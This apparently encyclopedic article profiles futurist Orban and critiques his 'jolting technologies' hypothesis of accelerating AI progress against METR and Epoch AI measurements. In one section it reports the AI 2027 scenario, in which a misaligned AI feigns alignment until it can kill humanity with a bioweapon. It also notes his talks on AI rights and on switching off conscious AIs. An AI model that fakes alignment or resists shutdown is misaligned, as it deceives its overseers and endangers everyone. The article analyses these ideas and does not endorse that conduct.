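Orban's best-documented current position is at Al Liwan Group in Abu Dhabi. He announced in December 2025 that he was joining as Head of Innovation, described the job as "embedding advanced technologies into every layer of the organisation" and connected it with the future of finance. Signal also lists him as managing director of Al Liwan Labs. The move is slightly at odds with his earlier writing, since he is now helping an established company use technologies he expected to weaken such companies.

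### Speaking

Orban has worked as a speaker and consultant since 2004, and clients can book him through agencies. According to his biographies, he has given more than 100 keynote speeches for organisations including Cisco, Oracle, Roche and Accenture. That total has probably not been updated, because Grupo BCC and Champions Speakers both give it, although Champions Speakers' page includes an appointment from 2025 and Grupo BCC's includes nothing after Network Society Ventures.

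Orban gave a keynote at the first Ethereal Summit, a blockchain conference in New York, in May 2017, and another at Blockchain Unbound in Puerto Rico in March 2018. In both speeches, he said blockchain would reorganise society. Champions Speakers credits him with seven TEDx talks, the latest in 2023 on AI.

AI has since become his main subject. In September 2025 he spoke at the Futurists X Summit in Dubai about how people could flourish alongside AI and robots. On 22 May 2026 he argued for the rights of AIs in a talk at Bicocca, the Milan district whose university had hosted his Second Life talk nineteen years earlier. He published the 2026 talk as *Artificial Persons, Human Freedoms*.

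## The jolting technologies hypothesis and his views on AI

Orban publicly discussed the dangers of AI long before he argued for the rights of AIs at Bicocca. In November 2011 he talked with Danaylov about humanity's chances of surviving the technological singularity, a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. They also discussed Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, and his arguments against technological progress. Danaylov's written introduction lists these subjects but not Orban's answers, so the book Orban finished four years later is a better guide to his views.

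### *Something New* and cautious optimism

Hoepli published Orban's book *Something New: AIs and Us* in Italian as *Singolarità*. Orban recalls in *Ten Years Later* that he wanted readers to think about AI at the level of a civilisation, not of an individual mind. He argued that past certain thresholds, AI would change how societies coordinate and produce knowledge, as well as automating tasks. According to the blurb for the 100-page Kindle edition, Orban (2020), the singularity is 20 to 30 years away, and many experts consider it among the most promising and most dangerous moments in history.

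Orban gave his own views in a May 2016 interview with the Italian literary supplement *la Lettura* (IEET carries an English version). He described the singularity as the move from "restricted" AI, such as the vision system of a driverless car, to "strong" AI that can adapt itself to general goals. He imagined space probes that would choose to be tiny and exist in billions of copies, so that losing a few million would not matter. He also expected strong AI to run cities, where it would plan for climate change and an ageing population better than people have.

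The interviewer contrasted him with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who feared that such machines could destroy humanity. Orban replied, "There aren't any guarantees, but I'm cautiously optimistic." He thought the goals of these systems would depend on how people designed and rewarded them, and pointed out that a driverless car already stops at red lights even though its job is to reach the destination. A red light is an easy case because the rule is clear before the engineer starts. Orban acknowledged that engineers who build bridges can rely on a science, while those who write rules of behaviour for cars have no science of ethics. He proposed a worldwide programme to create one, on the scale of the Apollo moon landings.

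Orban was less hopeful about jobs. He expected driverless vehicles to put two million American truckers out of work, and he did not believe that these drivers, whose average age he gave as 55, would retrain as web designers. He thought a citizen's income deserved debate, and that people who could not adapt to the new world should still have a right to live in it.

About ten years after finishing the book, Orban released it free in four languages and listed what it had left out. He had assumed that sufficiently advanced intelligences would recognise the value of cooperation and shared goals. He had also largely ignored concentrated capital and competition between states, which are problems for his network society argument too. He now treats alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as an engineering, economic and institutional problem. He does not regard the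 gaps as failures, which is generous to the book, because much of the danger from powerful AIs is that they may not want to cooperate.

### From alarm to flourishing in 2025

Orban expressed the most worry in *AI 2027*, his April 2025 commentary on the scenario of the same name by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. The scenario has two endings. In one, an American company fails to fix a misaligned AI, and a later version pretends to be aligned until it can kill everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company shuts the misaligned system down, and the United States and China agree to monitor the hardware that runs powerful AI.

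Orban called alignment "scientifically unresolved" in reality as well as in the story. He rejected the old reassurance that machines have no goals of their own, because rewarding agents for completing tasks during training makes them seek goals. He wrote of an "AI emergency" and urged readers with the right skills to work on safety. He called humanity's survival "paramount", but he also wanted values such as curiosity and awe to survive "with us, or in any form". AIs that shared those values could satisfy that wish after humans had died out, though he clearly preferred that humans survive too.

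Five months later the emphasis had changed. In his Dubai keynote, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Human Flourishing In The Age Of AI And Robots* dates to 22 September, Orban promised that AI and robots would give people new "degrees of freedom" to design their lives. "Our most dangerous enemies are not smart machines, but dumb machines," he said, citing the million people who die on the roads each year and an aircraft that obeys a suicidal pilot when it could refuse. The aircraft is an awkward example for an optimist, because a machine that can overrule its pilot to save the passengers can also do so when the pilot is right.

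He treated trust as a question of performance. He argued that if people will not trust an AI that is 5% better than a human, engineers should deliver one that is ten times better. This is reasonable for driving, where accidents are common enough to measure, but a good average record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Orban had also surveyed people about AI and found that the longer they had used it, the more they expected to benefit personally, though they still feared for society. He answered that if each person benefits, society must benefit too, "as long as we want it to". That does not follow, because choices that benefit each person can leave everyone worse off, as when so many people drive that they cause a traffic jam. The Lifeboat Foundation's page lists "robust safety" among the needs he identified, but the edited transcript does not mention alignment.

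In an earlier commentary, Orban asked whether people should build conscious AIs and whether they should fear switching them off. His May 2026 talk, which made a case for the rights of AIs, was subtitled "a path to flourishing".

### From the rocket to the 2025 paper

Both the alarm and the enthusiasm rest on a claim about how fast technology changes. In 2016 Orban still described most technological change as exponential, but in an October 2019 podcast episode, *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2019), he announced a shift from accelerating to "jolting" change. He compared this to a rocket at full power, whose acceleration increases as it burns fuel and grows lighter. The comparison is limited because the rocket eventually runs out of fuel.

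Some of his early evidence shows only that AI was growing fast. In *Jolting Technologies*, on his blog, Orban noted that the computing infrastructure available for AI grew more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, compared with about sevenfold under Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every couple of years. In 2025 he cited a millionfold gain over ten years at the chip maker NVIDIA, compared with less than a thousandfold "if it were merely exponential". But a quantity that doubles every six months also grows a millionfold in ten years, so he was comparing a fast exponential with a slow one.

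The 2020 episode, *NVIDIA Proves That AI Is Jolting*, used a better kind of evidence, a change in the doubling time itself. Orban (2020) said that Stanford University had reported two years earlier that AI power doubled every four months, and that NVIDIA now put it at two. He predicted a doubling time of about one month by 2022, which would mean 4,096-fold growth in a year, but admitted that he had "very few data points". By April 2025 he was writing that AI power might double every three to six months, which is slower than the two months he had accepted in 2020. The two figures probably measured different things, and Orban never settled on one quantity to track. If they did measure the same thing, AI growth had slowed.

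*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, July 2025) supplied the mathematics. It writes C(t) for an AI system's capability at time t, for example the number of problems it solves in a day. The first derivative, C′, is the speed of improvement. The second, C″, is the acceleration, and the third, C‴, is the jolt, the rate at which the acceleration changes. Orban then divides the jolt by capability to get a normalised jolt, J = C‴/C, which removes the unit of capability and makes different benchmarks easier to compare. The hypothesis is that AI shows a sustained positive jolt. He calls any such growth "superexponential".

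He allows for shortages by multiplying J by the unused share of a scarce resource, such as energy or computing power. The jolt halves when AI uses half of the resource and falls to zero when none is left. But zero jolt only means that acceleration stays constant, so capability would keep rising at an increasing speed even with the resource exhausted. The formula therefore cannot describe progress that levels off.

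Orban also built a detector and tested it on simulated series that followed exponential, S-shaped and jolting curves, with added noise. The detector smoothed each series, estimated its derivatives and identified jolts by their peak height, shape and duration. At low noise it found 95% of the jolts and raised a false alarm on 5% of the series without one. At medium noise the rates were 92% and 8%, and at high noise 85% and 15%. If one in ten real technologies were jolting, about three in five alarms at the high-noise rates would be false.

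These results show that the software can find a pattern Orban put into the data himself. He says so in the abstract and again in the conclusion, where he calls validation on real data "essential". He presents his analysis of real benchmarks as a plan. He is less careful in the discussion, where he says his "empirical explorations" support the hypothesis, and in *Research & Code Repository*, where he presents the code as "empirical studies supporting" it.

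### Why a positive jolt is not enough

The definition has a problem that no data can fix. Readers can repeat the following check with basic calculus, but it does not come from a published critique.

Ordinary exponential growth can be written as C = e^(kt), with k positive. Each differentiation multiplies the function by k, so the third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is always positive, and the normalised jolt is the constant k³. Under Orban's definition, every growing exponential is therefore superexponential, including Moore's law, which he wanted to go beyond.

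The curve t³ jolts forever because its third derivative is always 6, but its doubling time lengthens from 2.6 years at year ten to 5.2 years at year twenty.

The doubling time falls only if the relative growth rate C′/C rises. The derivative of that rate is (C·C″ − C′²)/C², so C·C″ must exceed C′², a condition that does not involve the third derivative.

| Capability curve | Third derivative | C·C″ compared with C′² | Doubling time |
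|---|---|---|---|
| t³ | positive | smaller | lengthens |
| t·e^(kt) | positive | smaller | lengthens towards a constant |
| e^(kt) | positive | equal | constant |
| 1/(T − t), for t before T | positive | larger | shrinks |

All four curves pass Orban's test, but only 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches T, has the shrinking doubling times he describes. Orban says his definition distinguishes jolting growth from t·e^(kt), but that curve also passes the test.

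Orban noticed part of this, writing that a positive jolt is "necessary but not sufficient" for shrinking doubling times and that the jolt must also be large enough relative to the lower derivatives. In the next paragraph, however, he reasons that rising acceleration implies a rising relative growth rate, and calls shorter doubling times "a direct consequence of a positive jolt". This second paragraph contradicts the first and is mistaken, but the rest of his argument depends on it. A positive jolt is not strictly necessary either. The curve 1 + t² has a third derivative of zero, but its relative growth rate rises until t = 1.

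Orban's paper also offers a second measure, C‴·C/(C′·C″), which equals one third for t³, one for an exponential and three for 1/(T − t). Unlike his threshold of zero, a threshold of one would separate these cases, though it is still not an exact test. It is simpler to plot the logarithm of capability and see whether the curve bends upwards. This is equivalent to checking whether C·C″ > C′², and it avoids estimating a third derivative from noisy data.

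### What METR and Epoch AI measured

About a week after publishing, Orban believed he had his real data. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of task it expects an agent to complete successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR had found that this horizon doubled every seven months on software tasks. Orban (2025) announced in *Jolting Technologies Hypothesis Confirmed in Real-Time* on 15 July that the doubling time had dropped to four months.

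METR had not reported that. Four months was the median doubling time across nine other benchmarks, which covered subjects from mathematics to self-driving and had doubling times ranging from 2.5 to 17 months. Orban had compared two different sets of tests, but his hypothesis required comparing the same set at two different dates. METR did mention that recent models such as OpenAI's o3 were above its software trend, which was better evidence for him, but it gave no new doubling time. He repeated the claim in Dubai.

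Six months later, METR published figures that came closer to supporting him. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and fitted the trend over different periods. The annual growth in the last column is calculated from the doubling times.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
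| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The software trend sped up, with a doubling time since 2023 of a little over four months. Orban's number was about right, although the evidence he gave for it was wrong. Part of the change comes from METR's new tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period. METR also measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows METR's results up to April 2026, with doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023.

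The test is also running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has warned since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If doubling times keep shrinking, the clearest evidence should come from models that score above 16 hours.

A shorter doubling time in recent years could mean that the pace is increasing continuously, as Orban believes, or that it changed once. In data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also called a plain exponential a good fit, but predicted that superexponential growth would eventually matter.

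Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. It tested how well each curve, when fitted to earlier models, predicted the results of later ones. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated since 2023. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and another for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

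A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, so Epoch AI's result for METR's horizon describes one exponential followed by a faster one. The doubling time drops only once, whereas the hypothesis requires it to keep falling. Epoch AI does not rule that out, because several curves that keep accelerating predicted almost as well on individual measures. The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks, because the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and laboratories can easily train models. The fourth measure, in which models had five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

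AI progress has sped up, at least in programming and mathematics, but whether it will keep speeding up remains open. Orban's definition doesn't help answer either question, because the slower trend before reasoning models already had a positive third derivative. In *About Jolting Technologies*, Orban describes a looser version of his idea, in which sudden jolts interrupt phases of exponential growth. This version fits better, since it is close to what Epoch AI found, but it differs from the paper's hypothesis and does not predict that doubling times will keep falling between jolts.

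### Governance at jolting speed

Orban thinks governments react too slowly for this kind of technology, and the paper proposes ways to shorten the delay. He wants continuous monitoring of AI progress and rapid response teams for new risks. Regulators would run sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision and with more flexible rules. Laws would have sunset clauses, so they would expire unless legislators renewed them. He also calls for international cooperation, retraining and stronger safety nets for workers.

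Monitoring is the strongest of these proposals because it is useful whether or not he is right about jolts, and it would produce the long records his hypothesis lacks. Sunset clauses are riskier. They would clear away obsolete rules, but useful protections would also lapse if a parliament couldn't agree to renew them. They may also be too slow. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold during the life of a two-year law.

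The proposals reflect Orban's optimism, since they assume that AI will keep advancing and that institutions can learn to keep up. In the better ending of AI 2027, a decision to halt a dangerous system saves humanity, but none of the proposals gives anyone the power to do that. In Dubai, Orban predicted that people would "make mistakes by the million and learn from them". Sandboxes and response teams suit mistakes that people survive, but his proposals could provide at most an earlier warning of the bioweapon in the other ending.
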